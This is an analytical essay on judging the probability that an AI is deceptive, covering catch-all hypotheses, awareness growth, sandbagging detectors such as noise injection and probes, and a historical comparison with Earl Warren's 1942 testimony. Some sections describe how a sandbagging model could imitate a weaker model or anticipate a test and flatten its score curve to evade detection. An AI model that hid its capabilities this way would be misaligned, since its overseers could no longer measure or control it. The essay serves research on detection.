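One way to avoid the problem is to include a hypothesis for whatever is missing from the list. Abner Shimony called this kind of hypothesis, roughly "something I haven't thought of", a *catch-all*. If the developer had started with 40% for an honest AI, 40% for a clumsy deceiver and 20% for something else, she could have taken the probability of a skilled deceiver out of that 20% when she thought of it. Her list would have been complete from the beginning, so the rule would have applied throughout.

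The usual objection is that nobody can say how probable a catch-all is. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson traces this objection through several decades of writing, including Wesley Salmon's complaint in 1990 of the catch-all's "utter intractability". The reasoning is that people judge a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, and they can't do this when they don't know the hypothesis's content. In the AI case, the developer would need to estimate how often the AIs she hasn't thought of would pass her test. If they all would, a clean result would raise the catch-all's probability from 20% to 31%. If half of them would, it would lower that probability to about 19%.

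De Canson replies that people often know something useful about what they haven't thought of. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or a poetry collection. If they know the giver loves experimental literature, they have good reason to think it is something else. She adds that familiar hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A person might know exactly what a novel is but have no idea whether the giver would prefer to give a novel or poems.

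Steele and Stefánsson have a different worry. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person would seem to need a grasp of the full set of possibilities, which the person lacks. They accept that someone can assign probabilities to vague hypotheses, but doubt that rationality requires everyone to include a catch-all.

For developers, de Canson's reply seems good enough. They can use past investigations of AI systems to estimate how often the explanation was one nobody had listed. That estimate would be rough, but so is the 60% for a skilled deceiver. Including a catch-all would also have given the developer a reason not to take the 9% at face value.

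Another approach is to add new hypotheses to the list while keeping as much of the old opinion as possible. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when people become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. The developer followed this principle, since she gave an honest AI and a clumsy deceiver 50% each on her old list and 20% each on the new one. But the principle doesn't determine how probable the new hypothesis should be. She would also have followed it if she had given the skilled deceiver 1% or 99% and split the rest equally between the other two.

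Even this modest requirement has counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he hadn't considered. He now thinks an affair is less probable relative to an ordinary warm friendship. The ratio between two possibilities he had already considered has changed, and he seems perfectly rational.

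Noticing a missing hypothesis can lower suspicion of an AI in the same way. Developers who read a transcript full of false statements might consider only two explanations, that the model is deceptive or that it is honest but confused. If they then realise that it may have been playing a role, the case for deception becomes weaker. So finding that a hypothesis was missing doesn't by itself make deception more likely.

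A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the man first becomes aware of the party, which doesn't change the old ratios, and then learns something that does. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between these supposed stages that he could have learned from. They also reject the reply that "they are having an affair" means something different once he has thought of the party. If every new possibility changed the meaning of the old hypotheses, a principle about keeping their ratios would never apply.

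### One word for the old hypothesis and the new one

Another pair of counterexamples is closer to the AI case because, in both, a single label covers a possibility the person already knew about and one they have just noticed. In Mahtani (2021), *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a 50% probability to it being Bob and 50% to it being the landlord. The guest treats "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" as equivalent. The guest then realizes that there might be another tenant.

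If all the old ratios stay the same, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. It seems more natural for Bob and the landlord to each lose some probability, so that "the singer is a tenant" rises above 50%.

Mahtani compares this with a fair ten-pence coin. A person gives heads and tails a 50% probability each, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then discover that a few coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same, but tails should clearly stay at 50%, split between the lion and Stonehenge. Steele and Stefánsson had earlier proposed that people must keep the old ratio between two hypotheses only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the choice between them. Mahtani finds that this gives a sensible answer for the singer but the wrong one for the coin, because it keeps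 heads and the lion equal and so pushes heads below 50%.

On the developer's old list, "deceptive" and "clumsy deceiver" meant the same thing and had a probability of 50%. When she thinks of the skilled deceiver, she has the same choice as before. She can let the total probability of deception rise, perhaps to 80%, as in the singer example, or keep it at 50%, as in the coin example. If she keeps it at 50% and splits it equally between the two kinds of deceiver, a clean result would lower the probability of deception to about 35%.

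The right choice depends on how she reached the original 50%. Suppose she had good evidence that half of the AIs trained in this way become disposed to mislead their developers, whether or not they do it well. That evidence works like the fairness of the coin, and learning that some deceivers are skilled gives her no reason to change the total. But if she reached 50% by estimating how likely the AI was to be the one kind of deceiver she could imagine, the example of the singer is the better guide, and she should raise the total.

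Some people might set their probabilities by counting the possibilities. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines someone who knows nothing about a friend's politics and gives equal probabilities to liberal, centrist and conservative. On learning that there are two kinds of liberal, they give each of the four positions a quarter, so the probability of "liberal" rises from a third to a half. Pettigrew thinks this can be reasonable, because it is what the person would have done if they had known about all four positions from the start.

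The toy example in the comments has a similar prior. Suppose someone gives honesty and deception 50% each, then notices that there are two kinds of deceiver and gives all three types equal weight. Their probability of deception rises to 2/3 before they run any test. If they also divided honest AIs into two kinds, those that care about honesty and those that have never had a reason to lie, equal weights would bring it back to 50%. A prior that depends on how many types someone lists is a weak basis for accusing an AI, and developers with any evidence about how common each type is should use that instead.

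In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by proposing that people should first revise their set of possibilities and only then extend their probabilities to it. The developer would first decide whether "deceptive", as she had used the word, covered skilled deceivers, and then ask how probable they are. That order makes sense because until she decides, she can't tell which of her old probabilities to preserve.

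No principle yet determines what the new probabilities should be. Pettigrew examined six arguments for updating on evidence by conditionalization and asked what each would imply for awareness growth. The arguments supported three different answers, ranging from no constraint to a constraint he considers implausibly strict. He concludes that people have much more freedom in responding to new possibilities than in responding to new evidence. The developer who moves from 50% to 80% may therefore have broken no rule, but she can't cite the test as her reason.

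### A table of faults

There are at least five ways to end up with two results that both seem to point to deception.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label too coarse | "Deception" means one kind of AI after a flag and another after a clean result | Follow each kind through both results | Give each kind its own name and prior |
| Hypothesis missing | The reasoner judges a clean result with an AI in mind that the prior left out | Describe the AI that would produce this result and look for it on the list | Add it, set new priors for the moment before the test and recalculate |
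| Baseline shifted | The reasoner compares the final belief with one from before earlier evidence, such as the precursors | Ask when the prior dates from | Start from the belief held just before the test |
| Results not exhaustive | The reasoner has left out a result that would lower suspicion | See whether the probabilities of the results add up to 1 | Add the missing result and its posterior |
| Numbers incoherent | The reasoner chose each posterior by feel | Look for one set of weights that works for every hypothesis | Recalculate from the prior, catch rate and false alarm rate |

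If the list of results is incomplete, both of the listed ones really can raise the probability of deception. Suppose that a test sometimes ends without a verdict because the AI's answers are too muddled to score, and that honest AIs give muddled answers more often because they haven't prepared a story. With a prior of 30% and some invented rates, the results might be:

| Result | If deceptive | If honest | Chance of the result | Probability of deception afterwards |
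|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 50% | 10% | 22% | 68% |
| Clean result | 40% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| No verdict | 10% | 60% | 45% | 7% |

The average is 30%, as it should be. A developer can correctly say here that a flag and a clean result would both make her more suspicious, provided she also says that a test without a verdict would reassure her. If she discards the unscored runs and forgets them, her beliefs will seem to break the rule. The fault is easy to find because the probabilities of the two results she mentions add up to only 55%.

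The order in which to look for these faults partly depends on convenience. Checking the date of the prior and adding up the chances of the results takes a minute and requires no opinion about AI. Asking the reasoner to describe the AI they have in mind takes longer but reveals more. If they describe one already listed as "deceptive", the label was too broad. If they describe one that wasn't on the list, a hypothesis was missing. If they can't describe any AI that would explain their suspicion, they probably chose the numbers by feel.

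An apparent violation therefore proves that something is wrong, but it is only modest evidence that the hypothesis space is incomplete. In the comments on Jermyn's post, the list of three kinds of AI was complete, and separating the two kinds of deceiver removed the conflict. A violation is stronger evidence of a missing hypothesis when the reasoner has done the arithmetic, still rejects the posterior and can explain why, as was the case for the developer who rejected the 9%.

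Passing the check is even weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the numbers can be consistent even when nobody has considered one of the possibilities. Her original two hypotheses obeyed the rule, since a 45% chance of ending at certainty and a 55% chance of ending at 9% average to 50%. If she had trusted the calculation, she would have been far too confident in an AI that might have been a skilled deceiver.

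The opposite danger is adding a hypothesis whenever a result is unwelcome. After each clean result, a developer could imagine a deceiver skilled enough to pass that test too, and so stay as suspicious as she liked. Gaia's judges did something similar when they supposed that witches take care to seem virtuous. A developer who adds this hypothesis should say how probable it was before the test, give reasons for it that don't depend on the clean result, and name some other observation that would count against it.

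## When a clean result does count towards deception

### When honest AIs fail more often

A clean result raises the probability of deception if deceptive AIs set off the test less often than honest ones do, because its likelihood ratio is then above 1. Suppose the prior is still 30%, but the catch rate is 5% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Among 1,000 AIs:

| Result | Deceptive | Honest | Total | Share deceptive |
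|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 15 | 70 | 85 | 17.6% |
| Clean result | 285 | 630 | 915 | 31.1% |
| All AIs | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

A clean result now raises the probability of deception by about one percentage point and a flag lowers it to 17.6%, so the average, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 30%. Anyone who relies on this exception therefore has to treat a flag for deception as evidence of honesty.

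Someone could believe that a deceptive AI rehearses its story and never slips, whereas an honest one jokes, guesses and contradicts itself in ways that look like lying. They should then be relieved when the test reports deception. Most people who distrust clean results would be alarmed by that report, so they can't be assuming that the test flags honest AIs more often than deceptive ones.

Even if we accept that a failed test would then count as evidence of honesty, a clean result can raise the probability of deception only slightly unless honest AIs fail often. The increase is largest if the test never catches a deceptive AI, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of honest AIs that pass. With a 10% false alarm rate, that ratio is 1.11, which raises a 30% probability of deception to 32.3% at most. For a clean result to raise it from 30% to 50%, at least 57% of honest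 AIs would have to fail.

Some tests may flag honest models more often than deceptive ones. Applying Laplace's rule to the results from the first phase of the sandbagging contest gives an estimated catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 80%. At those rates, a clean result would raise the probability of deception from 30% to 52%, and a flag would lower it to 21%. But the estimates come from only five models, and Taylor and colleagues had an opposing team try to cause such errors, partly by training one sandbagger to imitate a genuinely weaker model.

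A more plausible reason to distrust a clean record is that it may be too clean. Suppose developers run a test ten times, the results are independent, and each run has a 10% false alarm rate. An honest AI will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Suppose also that half of deceptive AIs are so careful that they never set off the test, and the other half set it off 60% of the time.

| Flags in ten runs | Chance | Probability of deception afterwards |
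|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 38% |
| One or two | 41% | 0.4% |
| Three or more | 20% | 75% |

A perfect record and a poor one both raise the probability of deception above 30%. An ordinary record, which falls between them, lowers it close to zero, so the expected probability stays at 30%. A developer can therefore consistently find a perfect record suspicious, provided that an occasional flag would reassure her.

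### A score that falls in the largest models

Jermyn makes a better argument in the rest of his post than in its opening sentence, and it doesn't need this exception. He imagines a lab that measures the abilities needed for deceptive alignment in models of increasing size. The scores rise with size at first, then fall in the largest models. Larger models may be less likely to be deceptively aligned, or they may be better at hiding it. He thinks developers should be quite suspicious of the latter.

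The evidence here is the fall in score, not the absence of deception. A large model's low score is suspicious only because smaller models of the same kind have already scored higher. If the score doesn't fall, suspicion should decrease.

Suppose the developers think there is a 10% probability that their largest models are hiding their abilities. They think a fall is 50% likely if the models are hiding them and 5% likely if they aren't. The chance of a fall is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%, or 9.5%. A fall would raise the probability of hiding to 5/9.5, or about 53%, and no fall would lower it to 5/90.5, or about 5.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 10%, as the rule requires.

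Jermyn would also count it as good evidence against deceptive alignment if the scores never rose as the models grew, because at some size a model should have been unable to fully hide its growing ability. This assumes that the ability grows gradually. If it appeared all at once between one tested size and the next, the developers could miss the stage when it was visible.

Donald Hobson, a reader, doubted that the world would still look normal if models were capable enough to hide in this way. Jermyn replied that a model might be able to realise it should hide some abilities without being able to take over the world. If few models fall between those two levels of ability, the 10% prior is too high.

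### How often larger models do worse

The 53% depends heavily on the 5% chance of a fall with an innocent cause. Researchers call it *inverse scaling* when larger models do worse at a task. Jermyn regarded the known cases as rare exceptions and pointed to a contest that offered prizes for finding them.

The contest received 99 entries. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that 11 won third prizes for showing the effect robustly, and that nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. They suggest four causes, none of which involves hiding:

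- Larger models may follow memorised text over the instructions, for example by correcting a typo when asked to repeat a sentence exactly.
- They may imitate undesirable patterns in their training data more closely.
- They may do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as rounding to two decimal places when asked for two significant figures.
- They may be better at picking up a misleading pattern in the examples they are given.

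Any of these could lower a score for deceptive ability. For instance, a large model might repeat common statements from its training data that AI systems are unaware of their situation.

Some of the falls were temporary. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the 11 winning tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered, and on one it simply rose. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite shape on a task that tested whether instructions inserted into a text could mislead models. Performance improved with model size and then worsened, like the curve in Jermyn's argument.

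A contest that pays people to find falls can't show how common they are. A better source is *On the Limits of Scale*, in which Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families on questions about images. They compared smaller and larger models from the same family on each category of question. The smaller model got at least five more questions right in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, which is close to the 5% in the example.

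However, a family with several sizes has several chances to show a fall. With 222 categories in each of the four families, there are 888 sets of scores, and 171 of them (19%) include at least one fall. Many of these falls may be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. But a chance fall in the developers' own scores would be innocent too, so these cases belong in the estimate. Requiring a lead of ten questions reduces the number of cases to 132, so developers should decide in advance how large a fall would count.

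Other evidence suggests that innocent falls are fairly common. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on between 3.9% and 11.3% of individual problems, depending on the benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. The other 28 included flat trends, noisy trends and sudden improvements as well as falls. Sudden improvements could undermine the reassurance Jermyn draws from a score that never rises.

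A fall can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models did better under one scoring rule and worse under another, even though both rules were applied to the same forecasts. Giving models longer to reason can also lower accuracy on some tasks, according to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), so developers comparing models of different sizes should keep the amount of reasoning the same.

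The next table changes only the chance of an innocent fall:

| Chance of a fall if not hiding | Probability of hiding after a fall | After no fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 36% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 22% | 6.5% |

None of these studies measured how often deceptive abilities in particular fall as models get larger, but an estimate between 5% and 20% seems reasonable. Jermyn was right that a fall should make developers more suspicious. But at the upper end of this range, an innocent explanation would still be much more likely than the model hiding its abilities.

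### Four ways to investigate a fall

Jermyn proposed four tests to find out why the score fell. The most direct is to use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model. Taylor and colleagues tried several on their sandbaggers. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also flagged some benign models because those models overused double negatives. After the contest, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. Some prominent features in the sandbaggers concerned errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original model, which wasn't sandbagging, the most active feature during the evaluations concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. The researchers still disagreed about how much the method would have helped.

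Jermyn's second proposal was to impair the larger models and see whether they get better at anything. Impairment shouldn't give a model an ability it lacks, but it might break whatever makes the model hold back. He expected this to work best on models barely able to hide, so the peak in the scores would move towards larger sizes. If the third of five models had scored highest, the fourth might score highest after impairment.

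Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea by adding random noise to models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They tried about 100 strengths of noise, repeated the series five times with different random numbers, and divided each model's best score by its score without noise. Because this uses the best of many attempts, the ratio can slightly exceed 1 by luck. The average ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for models performing normally, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that the researchers had made underperform through instructions or training.

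The most relevant case was Mistral Large, which nobody had told to underperform. Given a note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic, it scored only 66.6% on 30 problems. Two copies with added noise scored 100%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. A simple classifier using the ratios distinguished sandbagging models from normal ones with 96% accuracy, even on models left out of its training.

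Taylor and colleagues had much less success with a version of the method. Their sandbaggers' average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. Scores often rose in both cases, so Taylor and colleagues called the method unreliable. If the ratios followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and 36% of the others.

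To compare the two studies, suppose developers have seen a fall and think there is a 53% probability that their models are hiding. With a 96% catch rate and a 4% false alarm rate, the impairment test would raise that probability to 96% if the impaired score rose and lower it to 4% if it didn't. With a 60% catch rate and a 36% false alarm rate, the probability would be 65% after a rise and 41% after no rise.

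Most of Tice and colleagues' models underperformed because a prompt told them to, and such prompted underperformance may be easier to disrupt than a trained habit of imitating a weaker model. Tice and colleagues also warn that noise may damage harder abilities before it stops a model from hiding them, which is a concern for deception because it probably requires planning. The test requires access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes, so outside evaluators often can't run it.

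Training worked better than noise for recovering hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration of a task restored a sandbagger's full performance on it. Some benign models improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Developers could still use it to remeasure abilities after a drop in performance, though models that researchers trained to sandbag may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

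Jermyn's third proposal was to test models on very different data, hoping that a model hiding its abilities would believe it had been deployed and reveal its real goals. The Mistral Large experiment shows why this might work, because the model's score depended on what it had read about deployment. However, such a test can expose only a model that behaves differently after deployment, and only if the model doesn't realise it is still being tested.

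The last proposal was to check which abilities had declined. Jermyn found it hard to see how situational awareness or planning could get worse as models get larger, so a decline in these would be especially worrying. He was less sure what to expect for tendencies such as myopia. Larger models may also better understand what people value, which could make some kinds of bad behaviour less common even if the models weren't hiding anything.

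Researchers have since measured how one of these abilities, evaluation awareness, changes with model size, and their results conflict. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models and found that evaluation awareness increased with size. They excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because they suspected these models had been trained on test material. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no sign of simple memorisation. The Qwen models' scores rose and fell irregularly with size.

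Manek found that accuracy fell steadily with model size in another family, Gemma 2. The smallest model correctly labelled 77% of prompts as coming from tests or real use, the middle one 61%, and the largest 51%, which is barely better than guessing. An innocent explanation is more plausible than hiding, although the fall should be very worrying by Jermyn's reasoning. A probe that used the models' activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt also got worse, falling from 0.76 to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It would probably still have found a strong signal if the largest model had been hiding what it knew. These models were also fairly small, which makes a strategy of hiding less likely. The case is therefore a reason to set the chance of an innocent fall above 5%.

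A strong internal signal with poor answers wouldn't prove that a model is hiding something either. The smallest Llama model had the strongest signal, at 0.87, but its answers were no better than chance. It also failed to give a readable answer to 40% of the questions, so it may just have been bad at following instructions.

Developers who measure several abilities should expect to see some fall for innocent reasons. If each of five abilities has an independent 5% chance of such a fall, there is a 23% chance that at least one will fall. A model trying to look harmless would have reason to hide every ability that might worry its developers, so a fall in all of them at once would be much stronger evidence of deception than a fall in one.

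### A model that expects the test

Jermyn points out a difficulty with his own argument. A deceptive model might realise that its developers will be suspicious of a fall, and let its score level off instead. To see the effect, we need to divide "no fall" into two results. The figures for models that don't expect the test match the earlier example:

| Score in the largest models | Chance if not hiding | Chance if hiding, test not expected | Probability of hiding afterwards | Chance if hiding, test expected | Probability of hiding afterwards |
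|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 5% | 50% | 53% | 5% | 10% |
| Levels off | 15% | 30% | 18% | 75% | 36% |
| Keeps rising | 80% | 20% | 2.7% | 20% | 2.7% |

If a hiding model expects the test, a fall in the score is no longer evidence of hiding, because it is equally likely whether or not the model is hiding. Levelling off becomes evidence of hiding instead. Developers who overlooked this would put the probability of hiding at 18% after the score levelled off, when it should be 36%.

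The sandbagger that imitated a weaker model shows how this could happen. If a large model imitated the next smaller one, the two would get the same score and the curve would be flat.

Developers could respond by being more suspicious of scores that level off, but a capable enough model might expect this too. In the extreme case, a hiding model's scores would fall 5% of the time, level off 15% of the time and keep rising 80% of the time, exactly as an honest model's would. The probability that the model is hiding would then stay at 10% whatever the developers saw.

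Jermyn suggests that developers set a "trusted level" of measured deceptive ability, low enough for them to be confident a model isn't deceptively aligned, and not deploy models whose scores reach it. If a deceptive model imitated an honest one whose score keeps rising, its own high score would then prevent its deployment. A model that had already passed the level could still deliberately score below it, so developers would need to increase model size gradually and test each size along the way. Jermyn admits that it would be hard to choose the level and to get competing labs to commit to it.

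### When no behavioural result is evidence

Jermyn thinks that deceptive ability will most likely keep rising with size. He concludes that, above some level, developers should stop trusting behavioural experiments "no matter what they show". This advice obeys conservation of expected evidence if it means that every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so that no result changes the developers' belief.

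His reason is that deceptive alignment could produce any experimental result. That isn't quite enough, because a result can be possible under both hypotheses and still be much more likely under one. In the table, a hiding model's score keeps rising 20% of the time, but this result is four times as likely if the model isn't hiding, so it lowers the probability of hiding from 10% to 2.7%. The experiments would be uninformative only if hiding and honest models produced each result equally often, and then developers would have to disregard flags as well as clean results.

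Alex Flint, another reader of the post, agreed with Jermyn and said the same applied to almost any behavioural measurement of an extremely intelligent system, because such measurements assume that the system isn't deliberately deceiving the people who make them. He thought it should be possible to examine the system's internals instead, but that nobody yet knew how to do this very well. Until methods for doing so improve, developers of a model above Jermyn's threshold would have to rely mainly on their prior, including what they know about how they trained it.

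## When the probability falls but the expected harm rises

A clean test result can make deception less probable and still raise the *expected harm*, which is the average of the harm each kind of AI would do, weighted by how probable that kind is. This can happen if the deceptive AIs that pass the test are much more dangerous than the ones that fail it. The distinction between probability and expected harm also matters in a long-running disagreement about Earl Warren, who argued in 1942 that the lack of sabotage in California was a sign of danger. His critics accuse him of a mistake about probability, but some of his defenders think he was talking about harm.

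### What Warren told the committee

Warren was California's attorney general when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. On 19 February 1942, President Roosevelt signed an order that let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose. The army used it to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Warren had pressed for the removal, and he spoke in its favour to a congressional committee in San Francisco on 21 February, the date given in the short transcript *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942).

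In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, Warren called the absence of sabotage and fifth column activity in California since the war began "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Many people, he said, took it to mean that the enemy had planned none, but it convinced him, more than perhaps any other factor, that the sabotage to come was "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed".

In the hearing record, Warren raises the lack of sabotage himself, though discussions of probability usually have him replying to a questioner who had pointed it out. He also gave reasons that the short quotation leaves out. He said that the Axis powers used fifth columns against every country they fought, and that anyone who thought they had not planned a wave of sabotage for California was living in "a fool's paradise". When the chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves before an attack,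 Warren agreed. He said sporadic sabotage would have made the authorities too alert for any real fifth column activity to succeed when the day came.

Warren was also suspicious of a lack of informants. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about subversion or disloyalty, and all said no. He found this "almost unbelievable", since German and Italian residents came forward readily. But he had told the committee that local officers were instructed to leave subversion to the FBI, so they were in a poor position to know. K. D. Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in southern California, had an effective network of informants among American-born Japanese. When he wanted the membership list of an ultra-patriotic Japanese society, he had its original books three days later, according to the National Park Service's *Executive Order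 9066*.

### General DeWitt and the later inquiries

A week before Warren testified, General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, sent the War Department his recommendation to remove Japanese Americans. In a passage reproduced in Digital History's *Personal Justice Denied*, he called the absence of sabotage so far "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would take place.

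DeWitt's statement is harder to defend than Warren's. Warren assumed a plan existed and drew a conclusion about its timing, whereas DeWitt offered the lack of sabotage as confirmation that sabotage was coming. His other reason was ancestry. *Personal Justice Denied* records that he wrote that "racial affinities are not severed by migration" and counted over 112,000 "potential enemies" on the coast.

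The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980, wrote that report. It found "not a single documented act" of espionage, sabotage or fifth column activity on the West Coast by an American citizen of Japanese ancestry or a resident Japanese alien. It concluded that military necessity had not justified the policy, which affected 120,000 people, and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

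According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, no person of Japanese ancestry was convicted of sabotage or espionage during the war. The commission is more guarded, saying that the few people convicted on the mainland of being illegal agents of Japan were "predominantly not ethnic Japanese", so some may have been.

Much of the supposed evidence of sabotage consisted of false alarms. DeWitt's final report on the removals cited signals from the shore to enemy submarines, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and could not substantiate any. In *Office Memorandum*, a note to a Justice Department colleague, Ennis complained of "numerous false statements" in DeWitt's report and advised the government not to cite it as a justification. In *Memo from Francis Biddle to Harold Ickes on DeWitt's Final Report*, Biddle (1944) told a fellow cabinet member that the FCC had refuted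 parts of it. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had already mocked the army over an incident in which the supposed saboteurs of some power lines were cattle scratching their backs on the wires.

### Absence of evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes used Warren's remark as an example of bad reasoning in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, and Yudkowsky later took the example from that book. They argue that a lack of sabotage is more probable without a fifth column than with one, so it must lower the probability that one exists. A fifth column might hold back for a while, but without one there would be nobody to carry out the sabotage.

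The lack of sabotage may not lower the probability of a fifth column much, because a patient fifth column could easily have held back for the ten weeks since Pearl Harbor. Suppose someone gives a fifth column a 50% probability and thinks it would have had an 80% chance of holding back until now. The lack of sabotage then lowers the probability to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If a fifth column were 99% likely to hold back, the probability would fall only to 49.7%.

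By conservation of expected evidence, failing to find evidence for a hypothesis, when that evidence might have turned up, lowers the hypothesis's probability. In that sense, absence of evidence is evidence of absence. The common objection that it isn't is right if "evidence" means proof, since "if there is sabotage, there is a fifth column" doesn't imply that if there is no sabotage, there is no fifth column.

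### Was Warren comparing three hypotheses?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought this criticism was unfair to Warren. Warren could have been considering three possibilities: no fifth column, one that commits sabotage whenever it can, and one that is waiting for an invasion. These correspond to the honest AI, the clumsy deceiver and the skilled deceiver, and a lack of sabotage to a clean result.

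The next table assumes that a waiting group would certainly have done nothing yet, which is the best case for the defence. Both priors are invented, the first for Warren and the second for an imaginary sceptic.

| Hypothesis | Chance of no sabotage | Warren's prior | Afterwards | Sceptic's prior | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth column | 100% | 5% | 8% | 80% | 87% |
| Active group | 20% | 45% | 14% | 10% | 2% |
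| Waiting group | 100% | 50% | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Fifth column of either kind | | 95% | 92% | 20% | 13% |

Both people become more confident that a waiting group exists and less confident that a fifth column exists. Warren could therefore have been reasoning consistently, and much of what he said fits this reading. He drew a conclusion about timing, compared the plan to the surprise attacks on France, Denmark and Norway, and explained why a waiting group would avoid minor sabotage.

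One of Warren's sentences fits it badly. He said that "the only reason" California had not had a disaster was that the enemy had timed it for a different date. Another possible reason, which he mentioned only to dismiss, was that nobody in California was planning one. The lack of sabotage supported this just as strongly as it supported a waiting group, so the odds between the two stay at 10 to 1 for Warren and 1 to 8 for the sceptic.

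The defence shows that he didn't make a simple arithmetic error, but it doesn't justify his conclusion. The probability of a waiting group ends up at 78% or 11% depending on the prior, which has to come from evidence other than the lack of sabotage.

### Where the high prior came from

Warren's main argument was that the Axis powers used fifth columns everywhere. Many people believed that traitors had helped the Germans take Norway, and they had read that traitors had helped the Japanese in Hawaii too. Frank Knox, the secretary of the navy, told reporters a week after Pearl Harbor that the fifth column there had been the most effective of the war, "with the possible exception of Norway". West Coast newspapers ran headlines such as "Fifth Column Treachery Told".

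Knox's claim was unfounded. The FBI's agent in charge in Hawaii testified at a secret hearing that there had been no sabotage during the raid. That absence was important evidence against a waiting group. Months of quiet can't show whether such a group exists, especially when, as Warren said, "nobody knows" the date it will act. An attack can, because that is what the group is supposed to be waiting for. Curtis Munson, a businessman who reported to the White House on Japanese Americans, remarked after Pearl Harbor that "an attack is the proof of the pudding".

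Suppose a waiting group in Hawaii had an 80% chance of revealing itself on the day of the raid, and that California was similar. The lack of sabotage that day would then have lowered Warren's odds of a waiting group against no group from 10:1 to 2:1. The two places weren't identical, so the real effect should have been smaller, but it was in the opposite direction from what newspaper readers had reason to expect.

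Warren also relied on maps of Japanese-held land, which showed farms near airfields, railways, power lines and nearly every other kind of strategic site. County officials had mapped only that land, so the maps couldn't show whether other farmers were just as close. Warren did offer one useful comparison, the Santa Ynez Valley, which had good land but no strategic installations and no Japanese farmers. But this was a single valley that he had chosen to support his case. When a congressman asked whether the buyers near aircraft factories might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren first said it was possible, then doubted it.

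He also had some evidence of sympathy for Japan. Japanese associations in California had collected money for Japan's armed forces before the war, and he quoted newspaper reports of the donations. The donations make it more probable that some members would have helped Japan, but they fall far short of showing an organised plan for sabotage.

"Fifth column" can mean a few agents or a large organisation. In January 1942, Ringle estimated that about 3% of ethnic Japanese in the United States, or 3,500 people, might act as saboteurs or spies, and thought that the authorities could identify them individually. Someone who accepted his estimate could be nearly certain that Japan had some sympathisers in California and still think an organised mass campaign very unlikely. Only a mass campaign would come close to justifying the removal of a whole population, and even then most of the people removed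 would be innocent.

A fifth column working for Japan did not have to be Japanese, either. Ringle, Munson and Hoover all had evidence that Japan preferred to employ white agents, who would attract less suspicion. Warren may not have known this, since the FBI and the navy did not share everything they had with state officials. But this evidence gave the government good reason to assign a lower probability to the hypothesis its policy depended on. Hoover told the attorney general that the case for mass removal rested on "public and political pressure rather than on factual data".

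### Was Warren talking about expected cost?

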